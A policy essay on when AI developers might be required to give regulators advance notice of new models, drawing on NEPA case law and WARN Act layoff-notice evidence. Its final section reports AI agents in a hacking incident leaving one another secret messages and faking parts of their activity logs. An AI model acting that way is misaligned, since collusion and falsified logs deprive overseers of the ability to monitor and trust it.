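For the breeder reactor, every answer favoured an immediate statement. The Commission had a detailed schedule up to 1980 and was confident of success. It admitted that its spending had slowed the development of other reactor designs. It also expected that by 2000 there would be 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste, which would stay dangerous for hundreds of years.

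The Commission's main defence was that NEPA covered individual plants, not whole research programmes. The court answered that nobody could build breeder plants until the programme had developed the technology, so the programme itself affected the environment. The Commission also argued that a statement on the programme would require looking into a "crystal ball". The judges did not accept this, because the Commission had already published a cost-benefit analysis with projections beyond 2000 and used it to persuade Congress to fund the programme. The analysis left out environmental costs, but the judges thought that if the Commission's forecasts were good enough to win funding, it could forecast the waste equally well.

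Under the ruling, the programme could continue, but the Commission had to write a statement, which it could amend as it learned more. The court also wanted agencies with long research programmes to check regularly, perhaps every year, whether a statement had become due, and to write down their reasons if they decided to wait.

In hindsight, the court was too confident about the reactor. The Commission had predicted that by 2000 breeders would have as much generating capacity as all American power plants had at the time. Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant in 1983, and nobody finished it. Any statement about the whole programme would therefore have described a lot of waste that never existed. That is a real drawback of early review, but I would not call such a statement useless, because the government was planning to spend $2 billion based on the same forecasts.

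### The four questions for an AI model

The invented model gives less tidy answers.

| The court's question | Before training (day −30) | Before first internal use (day 105) |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is success, and how soon? | Likely within months, though some runs fail | The model already works |
| What can the developer say about the effects? | Plenty about the inputs, much less about abilities | Early test results |
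| What can nobody undo? | Little, since the developer can still use the chips for something else | About $210 million of computing, and weights that a thief could copy |
| How severe could the effects be? | Possibly severe, but hard to judge for this model | Easier to judge from the tests |

(The $210 million applies Heim and Koessler's price to a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.)

The question about commitments favours notice before training, while the question about information favours waiting for the tests. The court never had to decide which matters more, but its approach to the "crystal ball" defence helps with the problem of weak capability forecasts in an early notice. The court asked whether the Commission relied on its forecasts for its own purposes, not whether they were accurate.

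Legislators could borrow that standard. If a developer tells investors that its next model will do most of a programmer's job, it can hardly also tell an authority that the model's abilities are too uncertain to describe. The law could require the developer to file whatever forecast it gave its board or investors. That would also make it harder to file a deliberately bland forecast, because an inspector could compare the filing with the original.

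The advice to record reasons for waiting suits internal use, which often has no clear first day. Every two weeks after pretraining, a developer could write a few lines on whether staff outside the evaluation team were using the model yet and, if it had not filed a notice, why not. In a dispute, the authority would then have an explanation written at the time. In the breeder case the Commission had no such record, and the judges gave little weight to the reasons its lawyers supplied in court.

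### The Supreme Court chooses a fixed event

The four questions did not last long as a legal test. In the next big case, environmental groups wanted a single impact statement on coal mining across the Northern Great Plains, which covers parts of four states. Federal agencies had studied the region and were deciding on individual mines, but they had no regional plan. The D.C. Circuit applied essentially the same four factors and concluded that the agencies were "contemplating" a plan and might soon have to prepare an impact statement.

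In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Under the Act, a statement is due when an agency makes a recommendation or report on a proposal, and the justices held that judges couldn't weigh other factors to require one earlier. If they did, agencies would never know exactly when their duty began, and opponents would sue over the timing. Agencies would also write many unnecessary statements, because many studies never lead to a proposal.

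Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, objected that courts could now correct a violation only when it was too late for a good remedy. Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) also argued that the decision undercut efforts to bring environmental concerns further into agencies' policymaking. Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* that agencies' budget requests need no impact statement. That removed another basis for the breeder ruling, which had treated the Commission's yearly funding request as a proposal to Congress.

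For AI, legislators can use the four questions to choose a trigger. The trigger itself should be a recorded event, so that a developer's compliance officer doesn't have to weigh the questions each time an engineer starts a run. The closest equivalent to a "proposal" is the moment when managers approve a run's budget or assign chips to it.

However, the organisation that must give notice also decides when to make its plan official, so a developer could call the first three weeks of training "preliminary" and approve the run afterwards. A second trigger based on compute use would fix this. For example, notice could be due at formal approval or before the developer uses 2% of the planned compute, whichever comes first. On a 90-day run at a steady rate, the developer would reach 2% in a little under two days.

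### Reviews that come after the commitment

Two later cases deal with agencies that waited too long. In 1995 the Makah, a tribe in Washington State, asked the federal government to help them resume hunting gray whales after a 70-year gap. In March 1996 a federal agency signed an agreement to seek a quota for the tribe from the International Whaling Commission. The agency finished its environmental assessment in October 1997, the day before the meeting that approved the quota, and found no significant effect.

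The Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) held that the assessment came too late. By signing the contract first, the agency had made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and an unfavorable finding might have put it in breach. The majority thought this had very likely slanted the assessment. They added that the agency could have avoided the problem by making its promise depend on the outcome of the review.

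Judge Kleinfeld dissented. He thought there was still time to change course, because nobody could harpoon a whale until the international commission agreed and the agency took further regulatory steps. He argued that it would have been premature to pay for the 200-page assessment before anyone knew whether a hunt was possible. He also noted that the majority had not identified any error in the assessment.

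Kleinfeld also worried that if judges treat signs of an early decision as evidence of bias, officials will stop writing their preferences down. A notice rule that depended on when a developer had privately reached a decision would likewise lead its managers to keep signs of that decision out of email.

California has a similar law. The California Supreme Court's *Save Tara v. City of W. Hollywood* (2008) concerned a plan to build about 35 apartments, nearly all for low-income seniors, on the grounds of a historic house. The city agreed to transfer the land to the developer and lend it $1 million if the project went through environmental review. The city argued that this condition left it free to reject the project.

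The court disagreed, because the city had already committed itself in practice. It had defended the project in public and planned to start moving tenants out. About $475,000 of the loan didn't depend on the review. The city's housing manager had told the council that the vote would "commit the city as long as the developer delivers". The court warned that a late review has to overcome "bureaucratic and financial momentum".

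The California Supreme Court also rejected the opposite extreme, a lower court's holding that review was due as soon as a project was clear enough to study. It thought this rule would obstruct the tentative agreements cities need to find out whether a project is feasible. The resulting test depends on all the circumstances, and West Hollywood's city attorney called it "completely vague", according to the California Planning & Development Report.

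The same momentum can easily build before an AI release. On day 150, the invented developer might promise the model to a large customer for day 210 and announce the date. A notice on day 180 would still arrive a month before release, but the developer would be in much the same position as the whaling agency. A clause making delivery "subject to government review" would help only if the developer could tolerate missing the date.

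Legislators could deal with this by requiring notice before the first binding promise to supply the model, if that comes before the ordinary deadline. This test would be much firmer than West Hollywood's because a contract has a date. Ordering chips on day −300 seems too early to count as a commitment to a particular model. The Ninth Circuit drew a similar line when it contrasted the whaling contract with a tentative schedule that the Forest Service was still free to change.

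### Dividing a project to shrink its review

An agency can also keep a review small by dividing a project and studying one piece at a time, which lawyers call segmentation. In a 1985 case that the judges in *Metcalf* relied on, the Forest Service planned to build a road for timber sales and study the effects of the sales afterwards. The court required it to study the effects of both the road and the sales before approving the road, because once the road existed, the sales would look worthwhile even if they wouldn't have been before it was built.

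The Supreme Court accepted part of this reasoning in *Kleppe*. If several pending coal projects will have a combined effect on a region, the agency has to consider their effects together. California's rules likewise define a project as "the whole of an action", not each separate approval.

Developers can split a training run to stay below a compute threshold, but the road case suggests they could also divide a project by purpose. A developer could file a notice that described pretraining as research and left out its plan to use the finished model for AI research in May. The training would then play the same role as the road, because using the model would cost fairly little and leaving it idle would waste $210 million. A notice before training should therefore include the uses the developer already has in mind, even if the developer can't yet give details.

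A 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, limits which effects American agencies have to study in an environmental review. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah after writing more than 3,600 pages about the railway's effects. An appeals court faulted the board for saying too little about the extra drilling at one end of the journey and the refining at the other, but all eight justices who took part voted to reverse. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the majority held that the board didn't have to study separate projects, and that courts should defer substantially to agencies on such matters. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that a court does not always have to cancel an approval because the review was flawed.

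Justice Sotomayor and two other justices reached the same result for a narrower reason. In their view, the board could not reject the railway over what oil companies might do, so it had no duty to study that. Their reasoning seems the better guide for AI, because misuse by strangers is one of the main risks of a released model, and a rule that excluded everything third parties do would leave that misuse out of the notice. A developer can prevent some misuse through safeguards or restricted access, so it could reasonably be required to describe the kinds it can prevent. Under either approach, the developer's own plans for internal use are not a third party's project.

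### How long reviews take

*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, covers 1,903 impact statements. The median time from the official start to the final statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024. Some took far longer, including 15 that took 13 to 14 years.

About 99% of reviews use shorter forms. The Transportation Department's environmental assessments took 9.6 months on average, but that figure covers only assessments the department started and finished between 2021 and 2023. The true average is probably higher, because the figure leaves out any that continued past the end of 2023.

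None of this would fit into the life of an AI model:

| Type of review | Length | Finish if it starts with the chip order (day −300) | Finish if it starts just before training (day −30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median impact statement in 2024 | 2.2 years | Day 503 | Day 773 |
| Impact statement at the legal limit | 2 years | Day 430 | Day 700 |
| Average Transportation Department assessment | 9.6 months | Day −8 | Day 262 |

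Even a review that began with the chip order would usually end after the buyer received the weights on day 400, unless the authority used the shorter form. Lawmakers can learn from NEPA when to require information from AI developers, but they can't require nearly as much of it.

The legal limit in the table dates from 2023, when Congress gave agencies two years for an impact statement and one year for an assessment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the time ran from the earliest of several events, such as the agency deciding that it needed a statement or telling an applicant that an application was complete. The agency largely controls both dates, so it can do some of the work before the official start. The Council on Environmental Quality measures the time from the agency's published notice that it intends to write a statement. Agencies can also do work before that notice, so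 part of the improvement since 2019 could come from later starting dates.

In 2025 the Council withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations after President Trump revoked the order that had authorised them, and individual agencies now rely on their own procedures. The Act and its deadlines remain, but the withdrawn regulations included an instruction to begin review early in an agency's planning. The judges in the whaling case had applied an older version of that instruction. If an AI law left an agency to define by regulation what triggers notice, that definition could be withdrawn just as quickly, without a vote in Congress.

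### Better decisions or longer documents

Much of the argument about NEPA concerns delay. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues that some lower courts turned a procedural duty into a tool for defeating big projects. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group on the other side, replies that reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. Both could be right, since a tool that defeats a few big projects may have little effect on the average one.

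Impact statements have become long. Their median length reached 490 pages in 2016, then fell to 312 in 2019 (R Street Institute, 2021). The institute also found that agencies with quick reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face lawsuits. That may be because the Forest Service makes more controversial decisions, not because its reviews are quick. But an official who believes that short statements attract lawsuits will write more pages, whether or not the decision requires them.

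The effect of reviews on decisions is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without a review. An agency may also drop its worst option early because it would have to describe the damage in public. In that case the review has worked, but the final statement will show the agency doing exactly what it proposed.

The court cases offer some examples, though they are too few to generalise much from. The Atomic Energy Commission gave a figure for the programme's total waste in its answer to the lawsuit, but left such figures out of its impact statement on the first demonstration plant. The lawsuit therefore put useful information on record that was missing from the narrower review, while there was still time to change the programme. The whaling agency's late assessment supported the decision the agency had already made. When the government approved a quota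 again, the Ninth Circuit held that it should have written a full impact statement, which gives some support to the suspicion that the first review was not critical enough of the plan.

It is reasonable to think that a review after the commitment mostly produces paperwork. The argument that early review leads to better choices rests more on common sense about sunk costs than on measurement. The judges who wrote about momentum were probably right, but they inferred the effect and did not measure it.

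### Private companies and confidential notices

NEPA requires the agency making a decision to study its environmental effects, in the hope that officials who have to describe a harm will take it more seriously. With an AI notice, the developer makes the decision and the authority only reads about it. The developer already knows most of what it writes down. Filling in the form might make its managers think about a risk they had overlooked, but most of the benefit has to come from what the authority does next, such as arranging tests or warning defenders.

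This arrangement also has the advantage that the authority receiving the notice should have no interest in whether the model succeeds, so it can review the notice more impartially than the Atomic Energy Commission could review its own work. The judges in the breeder case noted that an agency responsible for developing a technology may play down its dangers, which was one reason they wanted outsiders to see the statement. AI developers have the same incentive and more money at stake.

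The bigger difference is that NEPA depends on the public to notice when a review is missing. The whaling agency began its assessment only after two campaign groups complained in a letter in June 1997. It promised a review the next month and published a draft 28 days later. If AI developers' notices were confidential, outsiders wouldn't know when one was due and couldn't complain that it was missing, so an AI authority would have to find missing notices itself.

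Public lawsuits have limits as a way to enforce the law, even under NEPA. Environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases that reached the Supreme Court, according to *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*. They have won only in the lower courts, which now have to defer more to agencies. But without the threat of such lawsuits, the Atomic Energy Commission could have kept deciding for itself that it did not have to prepare an environmental impact statement for the programme.

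## Are notices given, and do they help? Evidence from plant-closure law

The best evidence on how often organisations fail to file notices, and on whether notice alone helps anybody, comes from the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN Act). The Act requires large American employers to announce closures and big layoffs in advance but lets them go ahead. Environmental lawsuits show when a review should start, but they offer little evidence on either question.

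### Sixty days' notice

Congress considered plant-closure notice bills every year from 1979 until it passed one in July 1988, according to Ehrenberg and Jakubson's *Why WARN?* President Reagan disliked the bill but let it become law in an election year. It requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give 60 days' written notice to workers or their representatives, the state office that helps people who lose their jobs, and local officials.

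An employer that closes a site must give notice if at least 50 people lose their jobs. If the site stays open, the employer must give notice when it lays off at least 500 people, or when it lays off 50 to 499 and they make up at least a third of the workforce. *Dislocated Workers* (Morra 1993) describes a manufacturer that laid off 475 of its 1,700 workers and owed no notice, because they were only 28% of the workforce.

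The Act adds up smaller layoffs within 90 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the example in *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003) of a company with 150 employees that lays off 20 people three times in 90 days. Together the layoffs affect 60 people, or 40% of the workforce, so the company owes notice unless it can show that they had separate causes and were not an attempt to evade the Act. This is firmer than the merger rule against avoidance, because the employer has to prove its reasons. But a company can still avoid giving notice by leaving 91 days between layoffs, and lawyers told GAO that some employers do space them out.

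The WARN Act also counts workers as having lost their jobs if their hours are cut by more than half for six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. An employer therefore can't avoid the Act by keeping everyone on the payroll for one shift a week.

An employer may give shorter notice if it is trying to raise money or win new business to avoid closing, if business circumstances arise that it could not reasonably have foreseen, or if there is a natural disaster. It must still give as much notice as it can and briefly explain why the notice is late.

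An employer that breaks the rules owes each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, minus any days of notice it gave. Courts disagree about whether to count calendar days or working days, so a worker on $200 a day who got no notice might receive $12,000 from one court and $8,400 from another. No agency enforces the Act, so workers and local governments have to sue in federal court.

### Exempt layoffs and missing notices

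GAO's first review covered 1990, the Act's second year. In 11 states, it found 650 layoffs of at least 50 people by employers large enough to be covered. The Act exempted 64% of these layoffs, mostly because of the one-third rule. GAO also found 149 closures that seemed to require notice. In 54% of them, the employer sent the state no notice. Of the employers that did file, 29% gave workers less than 60 days' notice. Late notice was a bigger problem for state offices, which received 20 of the 397 notices in a national sample after the layoff or closure.

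The second review covered the whole country in 2001. GAO matched notices against official statistics on closures and mass layoffs, with these results (the split between layoffs and closures in the last two rows comes from rounded percentages):

| 2001 | Layoffs | Closures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 7,097 | 1,253 | 8,350 |
| Exempt from the Act | 6,149 | 227 | 6,376 |
| Covered, with notice | About 250 | About 470 | 717 |
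| Covered, without notice | About 700 | About 550 | 1,257 |

Employers complied in only 36% of the cases where they seemed to owe notice, but far more events were exempt than in breach. About five-sixths of the 7,633 events outside the "with notice" row were exempt. Even if every employer had complied, the Act would not have covered three-quarters of all the closures and layoffs counted.

The 1,257 missing notices are probably not all breaches. The statistics didn't record every circumstance that might excuse an employer, and GAO could say only that these events "appear" to fall under the Act. Some employers had paid their workers instead of giving notice, or had asked them to sign away their right to it, often in return for severance pay. Others were confused by the Act, whose thresholds were the most common subject of the lawsuits GAO reviewed. States received thousands of questions a year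 about how the law worked.

Employers also filed many notices they didn't owe. States received 5,349 notices in 2001, but only 1,974 events seemed to need one. GAO attributes this to the law, which encourages employers to file when in doubt. Krolikowski and Lunsford (2022) mention in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* that Ehrenberg and Jakubson found the same in Pennsylvania. The low cost of giving notice may also help explain the extra filings, since 61% of the employers who answered GAO's earlier survey had spent less than $500 on it.

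This is mildly encouraging for AI. If a notice is easy to send and has no bad consequences for the sender, some companies will send it even when they are unsure they have to. But AI notice rules need clear thresholds, because the unclear ones in plant-closure law led to thousands of unnecessary notices and also gave some employers a reason, or an excuse, to send none.

### A law that took years to work

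Employers might have given even less notice without the Act, so low compliance doesn't mean it had no effect. Addison and Blackburn tested this in 1994 with a national survey of people who had lost their jobs. The share who reported at least 30 days' written notice did not rise from 1989 to 1991, the Act's first three years. They concluded that the Act had made at most a small difference.

The earlier studies stopped too early. Fallick, Jacobs and Krolikowski (2024), in *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act*, repeated the analysis with surveys up to 2022, covering about 45,000 displaced workers. The share with written notice rose from about 9% in 1990–1991 to about 20% in 1992–1993 and has stayed near that level. The increase appeared in every region at about the same time, as you'd expect from a federal law. Other national changes could also have produced that pattern, but it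 is hard to think of one that would have lasted 30 years.

Fallick and colleagues suspect that employers were slow to respond because they didn't know the rules or doubted that anybody would enforce them. A third of the employers in GAO's first survey were unaware of the Act's provisions or unclear about them, and lawsuits only began to increase in 1991. A similar delay would be a serious problem in AI, where a developer can release several generations of models in three years. The delay should be shorter in AI, though, because few companies are at the frontier and they have plenty of lawyers.

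Several states extended notice requirements to smaller companies or smaller layoffs, with no visible effect on the share of workers who got notice. The extensions were modest and the state samples small, so a small effect could have gone undetected. New York also lengthened the notice period from 60 days to 90 in 2009, and the median notice there promptly rose from about 60 days to about 90. It seems easier to get companies that already file notices to file earlier than to get other companies to start filing.

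### What workers do with the time

In GAO's first survey, 47% of employers believed that notice had helped their workers find new jobs sooner, but this is only the opinion of employers who had obeyed the law. The early American studies mostly compared workers at companies under the Act with workers elsewhere, adjusting for differences between them. These adjustments can miss important differences, because a company that gives proper notice may also be a better employer in other ways, or may have workers who could find new jobs more easily anyway.

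Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, use a better comparison from Sweden, where collective agreements entitle workers over 55 to a longer notice period. Workers who lose their jobs just after turning 55 should be much like those who lose them just before, apart from the extra notice. If their later careers differ, the notice rules are the likely reason.

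The older group spent less time out of work and moved to better-paid jobs. Each extra month of notice raised the wage in the next job by about 1.7%. The workers found that job no sooner or later, but they did more of their searching while still employed, which was 12% to 25% more effective than searching while out of work.

Some Swedish employers offered severance pay instead of longer notice, so the study also had to separate the effect of longer notice from that of the money. It used the fact that workers under 55 got larger severance payments when many of the colleagues laid off with them were over 55. Larger payments lengthened the time out of work and did not raise wages. Severance pay therefore didn't help workers find better jobs the way notice did, though a worker might reasonably still prefer the money.

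Notice also had costs. Workers' productivity fell by about a third after they received notice, and employers kept some people in jobs that were no longer worth doing. The gains were worth about 1.2 months of a worker's earnings, which left a modest net benefit of about 0.3 months after costs. That benefit could disappear if the estimate of lost productivity were somewhat too low.

The Swedish result supports advance notice when the recipient has a specific use for the time. A worker can apply for jobs, and a software company that learns of a new AI model that can hack software can patch its products. The study gives no reason to expect that notice would help an office with no plan for using the extra month.

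### What the notices show when somebody adds them up

State officials use layoff notices to send advisers to workplaces before people leave and become hard to find. For decades, the notices had almost no other official use. Then Krolikowski and Lunsford, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, collected about 75,000 notices from 33 states to see whether the notices, taken together, could predict job losses.

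They had reason to be doubtful, since the notices covered only about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs in 2014–2018. One or two large notices can also distort the monthly figures. In January 2003, for example, United Airlines filed two that affected almost 20,000 workers around Chicago. So they used a statistical model that treats each state's total as a combination of a national trend and local noise. A spike in one state has little effect on the model's estimate of the trend.

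The trend worked well as an early warning. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the number of workers named in notices rose sharply, three months before the matching rise in unemployment claims from mass layoffs. From 2008 to 2019, adding the notices to a standard forecasting model improved its predictions of the unemployment rate more than two months ahead. Krolikowski and Lunsford could also total a month's notices about two weeks after the month ended, while the main official survey of layoffs appears two months late.

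The notices became useful for forecasting the economy, though no employer filed one for that purpose. They could be used this way because they all gave the same few facts, such as the location, the expected date and the number of workers, and because someone eventually put them in one database.

An AI authority could do the same on a small scale. Suppose it employs ten testers and a proper test of a model needs four of them for a month, so it can test two models at a time. If five developers each give notice of a release planned for June, no single notice is alarming, but from all five the authority can see in April that three models will go untested unless it hires help. One developer that forecasts a big jump in hacking ability might be boasting, but if four out of five forecast it, software companies should probably start preparing.

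The statistical method would not carry over to AI, however. Krolikowski and Lunsford had about 2,600 notices a year, enough for errors to cancel out. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies only three new models a month, so one careless or dishonest filing could distort the overall result. Partial coverage is also a bigger problem for AI, because an authority that hears about 1.5% of models will almost certainly miss the dangerous one, even though a sample of that size can reveal an economic trend.

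### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York's layoff form has required employers to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if they tick the box, to name the technology. The state is in effect relying on companies to disclose something unflattering about themselves.

After nearly a year, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* None of the employers had ticked the box, and they gave reasons such as the economy, the end of a contract or a relocation.

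The zero might be partly accurate. The New York Fed surveyed firms in New York and northern New Jersey, and very few reported layoffs caused by AI. Some had cut back on hiring because of AI, which doesn't require a notice. Jobs can also disappear too gradually to reach any threshold for notice. LaMantia (2026), in *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women*, reports that Molly Kinder, who co-chairs the state's commission on the future of work, warned that offices could lose these jobs one or two at a time.

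Still, none of the 162 employers ticked the box. If 5% of them had a reason to tick it and answered honestly, the chance of that result would be 0.95^162, or about 1 in 4,000. If the true figure was 1%, the chance would be about one in five. So either automation played a part in hardly any of these layoffs, or some employers did not disclose it.

Companies have cited AI more readily elsewhere. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, attributed 54,694 cuts nationwide to AI in the first eleven months of 2025 and 142,393 in the same period of 2026, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. The 2025 figure is the fairer comparison with New York's first year. Companies may be much more willing to tell investors that AI is making them more efficient than to tell the state labour department that they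 laid off 200 people because of it.

The question's wording also makes it easy to answer "no." National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the legislature never changed the statute, so employers may think the question is optional. They may also be unsure what counts as automation or whether it must be the only cause of the layoffs. An employment lawyer told Giella that until there is clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." These problems arose even though New York's labour department is unusually thorough about layoff notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*.

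California has added a similar disclosure requirement to its statute, effective July 2027, which should at least settle whether employers have to answer. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the law leaves the thresholds, the 60-day period and the penalties unchanged, so it won't cover jobs cut one at a time. A pending New York bill might cover them, because it would count jobs lost to automation over twelve months.

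If developers had to say in a notice whether their model could cause serious harm, the result would probably be the same as in New York. They would have a strong incentive to say no, and the question is vague enough that few of them would be lying. It would be better to require facts that leave little room for interpretation, such as the model's score on a named hacking test or a list of the internal systems it can change. The authority could then judge the danger itself.

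### Exceptions that a developer would use

Employers use the WARN Act's exceptions most in a crisis. Before 2020, almost two-thirds of notices gave between 40 and 80 days' warning. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the median warning fell to about zero days, and it didn't begin to recover until October. Many employers correctly cited unforeseeable circumstances, but states still lost their advance warning in the months when they had the most unemployed people to help.

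An AI law would also need exceptions, and developers would most often invoke them for urgent security work or an unexpected capability. If an intruder were inside the developer's network on day 100 of the invented timeline, engineers should be able to use the new model to find the break-in without waiting. The law could allow this if the developer filed notice within 24 hours and returned the model to its closed test environment when the emergency ended. A flaw in widely used software might lead every developer to invoke this exception in the same week, as employers invoked theirs in 2020, so the authority should expect to sometimes get no advance notice.

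An unexpected capability is a much weaker excuse. An employer that loses its biggest customer may have to lay people off, but a developer whose model turns out to be surprisingly good at hacking can leave it in the test environment for another month, and the surprise is a reason to do so. The exception makes sense only for triggers that a developer can set off without deciding to, such as a compute total that passes a threshold after engineers extend a run. A rival's launch shouldn't count as unforeseeable, since every developer expects its rivals to launch products.

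The exception for failing companies would be the most dangerous one to copy. It presumably exists because news of a closure can scare off investors who might prevent it. A developer running out of money could use the same argument to justify selling its model weights quickly and without notice. But such a company may already be losing its security staff, and it may sell to whoever can pay soonest. Most of the reason for the exception disappears if the notice is confidential, because it wouldn't scare investors.

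WARN's rule on short layoffs is also worth borrowing. An employer owes no notice for a layoff of less than six months, but the Act applies if it extends the layoff beyond that. Similarly, an AI law could exempt research trials of up to two weeks by a named team, but require notice as soon as the developer decided to continue.

### Paying the penalty instead

An employer that fails to give notice owes back pay roughly equal to the wages it would have paid during the notice period. A company that wants workers gone immediately can therefore choose to pay the penalty instead of giving notice. It loses two months of work from people whose productivity would have dropped anyway, and it pays nothing if they never sue.

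An AI developer could also treat a daily fine as a price. Suppose it files five days before a release instead of 30, and the model brings in $10 million a day. The developer gains $250 million in revenue from the extra 25 days, while a fine of $1 million a day would take back only $25 million. A fine equal to the model's revenue over the missing days would remove the gain. Internal use has no such simple measure, because the model earns nothing directly but may be speeding up the company's research.

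Cederlöf and colleagues defend paying workers instead of notifying them. In their model, an employer does this when notice would cost it more than the notice is worth to the worker. Both sides end up better off because the worker who loses the notice gets the money. GAO saw a limit to this approach even for layoffs, since the state has less chance to help workers before they leave if they take cash instead of notice.

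With AI, the people who need the warning aren't party to any bargain over notice. If a developer pays a fine for a late notice, the money goes to the treasury, and a hospital that had no time to patch its network gets nothing. A legislature should therefore make clear that paying the fine doesn't discharge the duty to give notice, and that the authority can't waive a notice in exchange for something else, such as free access to the developer's models.

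### Who would enforce it

By December 1992, GAO knew of only 66 lawsuits under the WARN Act, although there were about 7,000 large closures and layoffs in 1990 and 1991 alone. Lawyers said few people sued because of the cost, the small rewards and the uncertain outcome. Local governments could win at most $500 a day for 60 days, or $30,000, and risked looking hostile to business. Morra suggested in 1993 that Congress give the Labor Department power to enforce the Act, but over thirty years later workers still have to sue.

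Private lawsuits would enforce AI notice duties even less well. Workers who lose their jobs without warning know they got no notice, but outsiders can't tell when a confidential AI notice is missing. A public body would have to enforce the duty, preferably one that isn't also trying to attract AI companies to its state.

That body could monitor companies much more easily than the Labor Department, which would have had to watch thousands of employers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an official could contact each of them every month. The law could also require a short monthly statement, signed by an executive, that the company has taken no step that required notice. A false statement would be much harder to explain than silence, which a developer could later blame on misreading the rules, and the executive signing it would probably check with the engineers first.

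## Can governments keep a notice confidential and act on it in time?

The body that enforces the duty must also keep notices confidential and act on them, and both are harder when notices come early. If a competitor obtained the invented developer's notice on day −30, it would learn the planned compute and rough schedule eight months before the release on day 210. A notice stolen on day 180 would give it one month's warning.

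An early notice gives a slow office more time, but someone still has to know enough to see from the plans that a data centre is badly protected, and to tell the developer before the run starts. If nobody reads the notice until day 60, filing early has done little except store the developer's secrets in one more place. A notice on day 180 is easier to interpret but leaves officials only a month to act.

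### Four possible recipients

The obvious federal body to receive notices in the United States is CAISI, the testing body that has agreements with five developers. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan. That is about a fifth of Heim and Koessler's estimate of the computing cost of a single run of 10^26 FLOP. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. IFP argues that $15 million is too little for the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISSI.

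According to FedScoop, Representative Obernolte proposed raising the centre's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Even $100 million might not buy much. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary published by IST, argues that running the tests is fairly cheap, but that classified computing facilities and experts whom AI companies also want to hire are expensive.

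The centre also lacks stable leadership. The White House removed a new director in April after four days, and the next one resigned within months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two anonymous former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the administration could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

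More money wouldn't give the centre any authority. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced them off the market in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. A law that required developers to notify the centre would therefore also have to specify which officials must respond to the centre's findings.

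The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, though many work on things other than frontier safety, such as industrial policy.

| Recipient | Resources | What developers must send | What it can do |
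|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | About $15 million; under a third of the British institute's staff | Nothing | Test models and give advice |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Uses the state's existing cybersecurity centre | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Pass on incident reports; the attorney general can sue |
| New York's new office | Part of the state's financial regulator | From January 2027: ownership statements, incident reports and internal-use summaries | Write rules and demand information |
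| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Article 52 notices and reports of serious incidents | Demand documents, test, restrict and fine |

Only the EU office is legally entitled to anything like advance notice of a particular model. The American offices would have to build a system for such notice while still learning to handle the reports they already get.

### California's first year

California has the longest American record because SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a secure portal where developers file and members of the public can also report incidents.

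The first big test was OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. A Cal OES official told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the law might not apply. The law covers four kinds of incident, and three require actual harm to people or property. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

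In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the hack met all these conditions. Later that summer, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. That report came out after the hearing, so Cal OES had answered before some of the most relevant evidence was public. Cal OES might still have been right, since the other conditions also had to hold. But a developer shouldn't need to settle such questions before it sends a first report, because officials get the facts from reports. An advance notice duty largely avoids this problem, because a developer knows when it is about to start a training run, however it interprets "deceptive".

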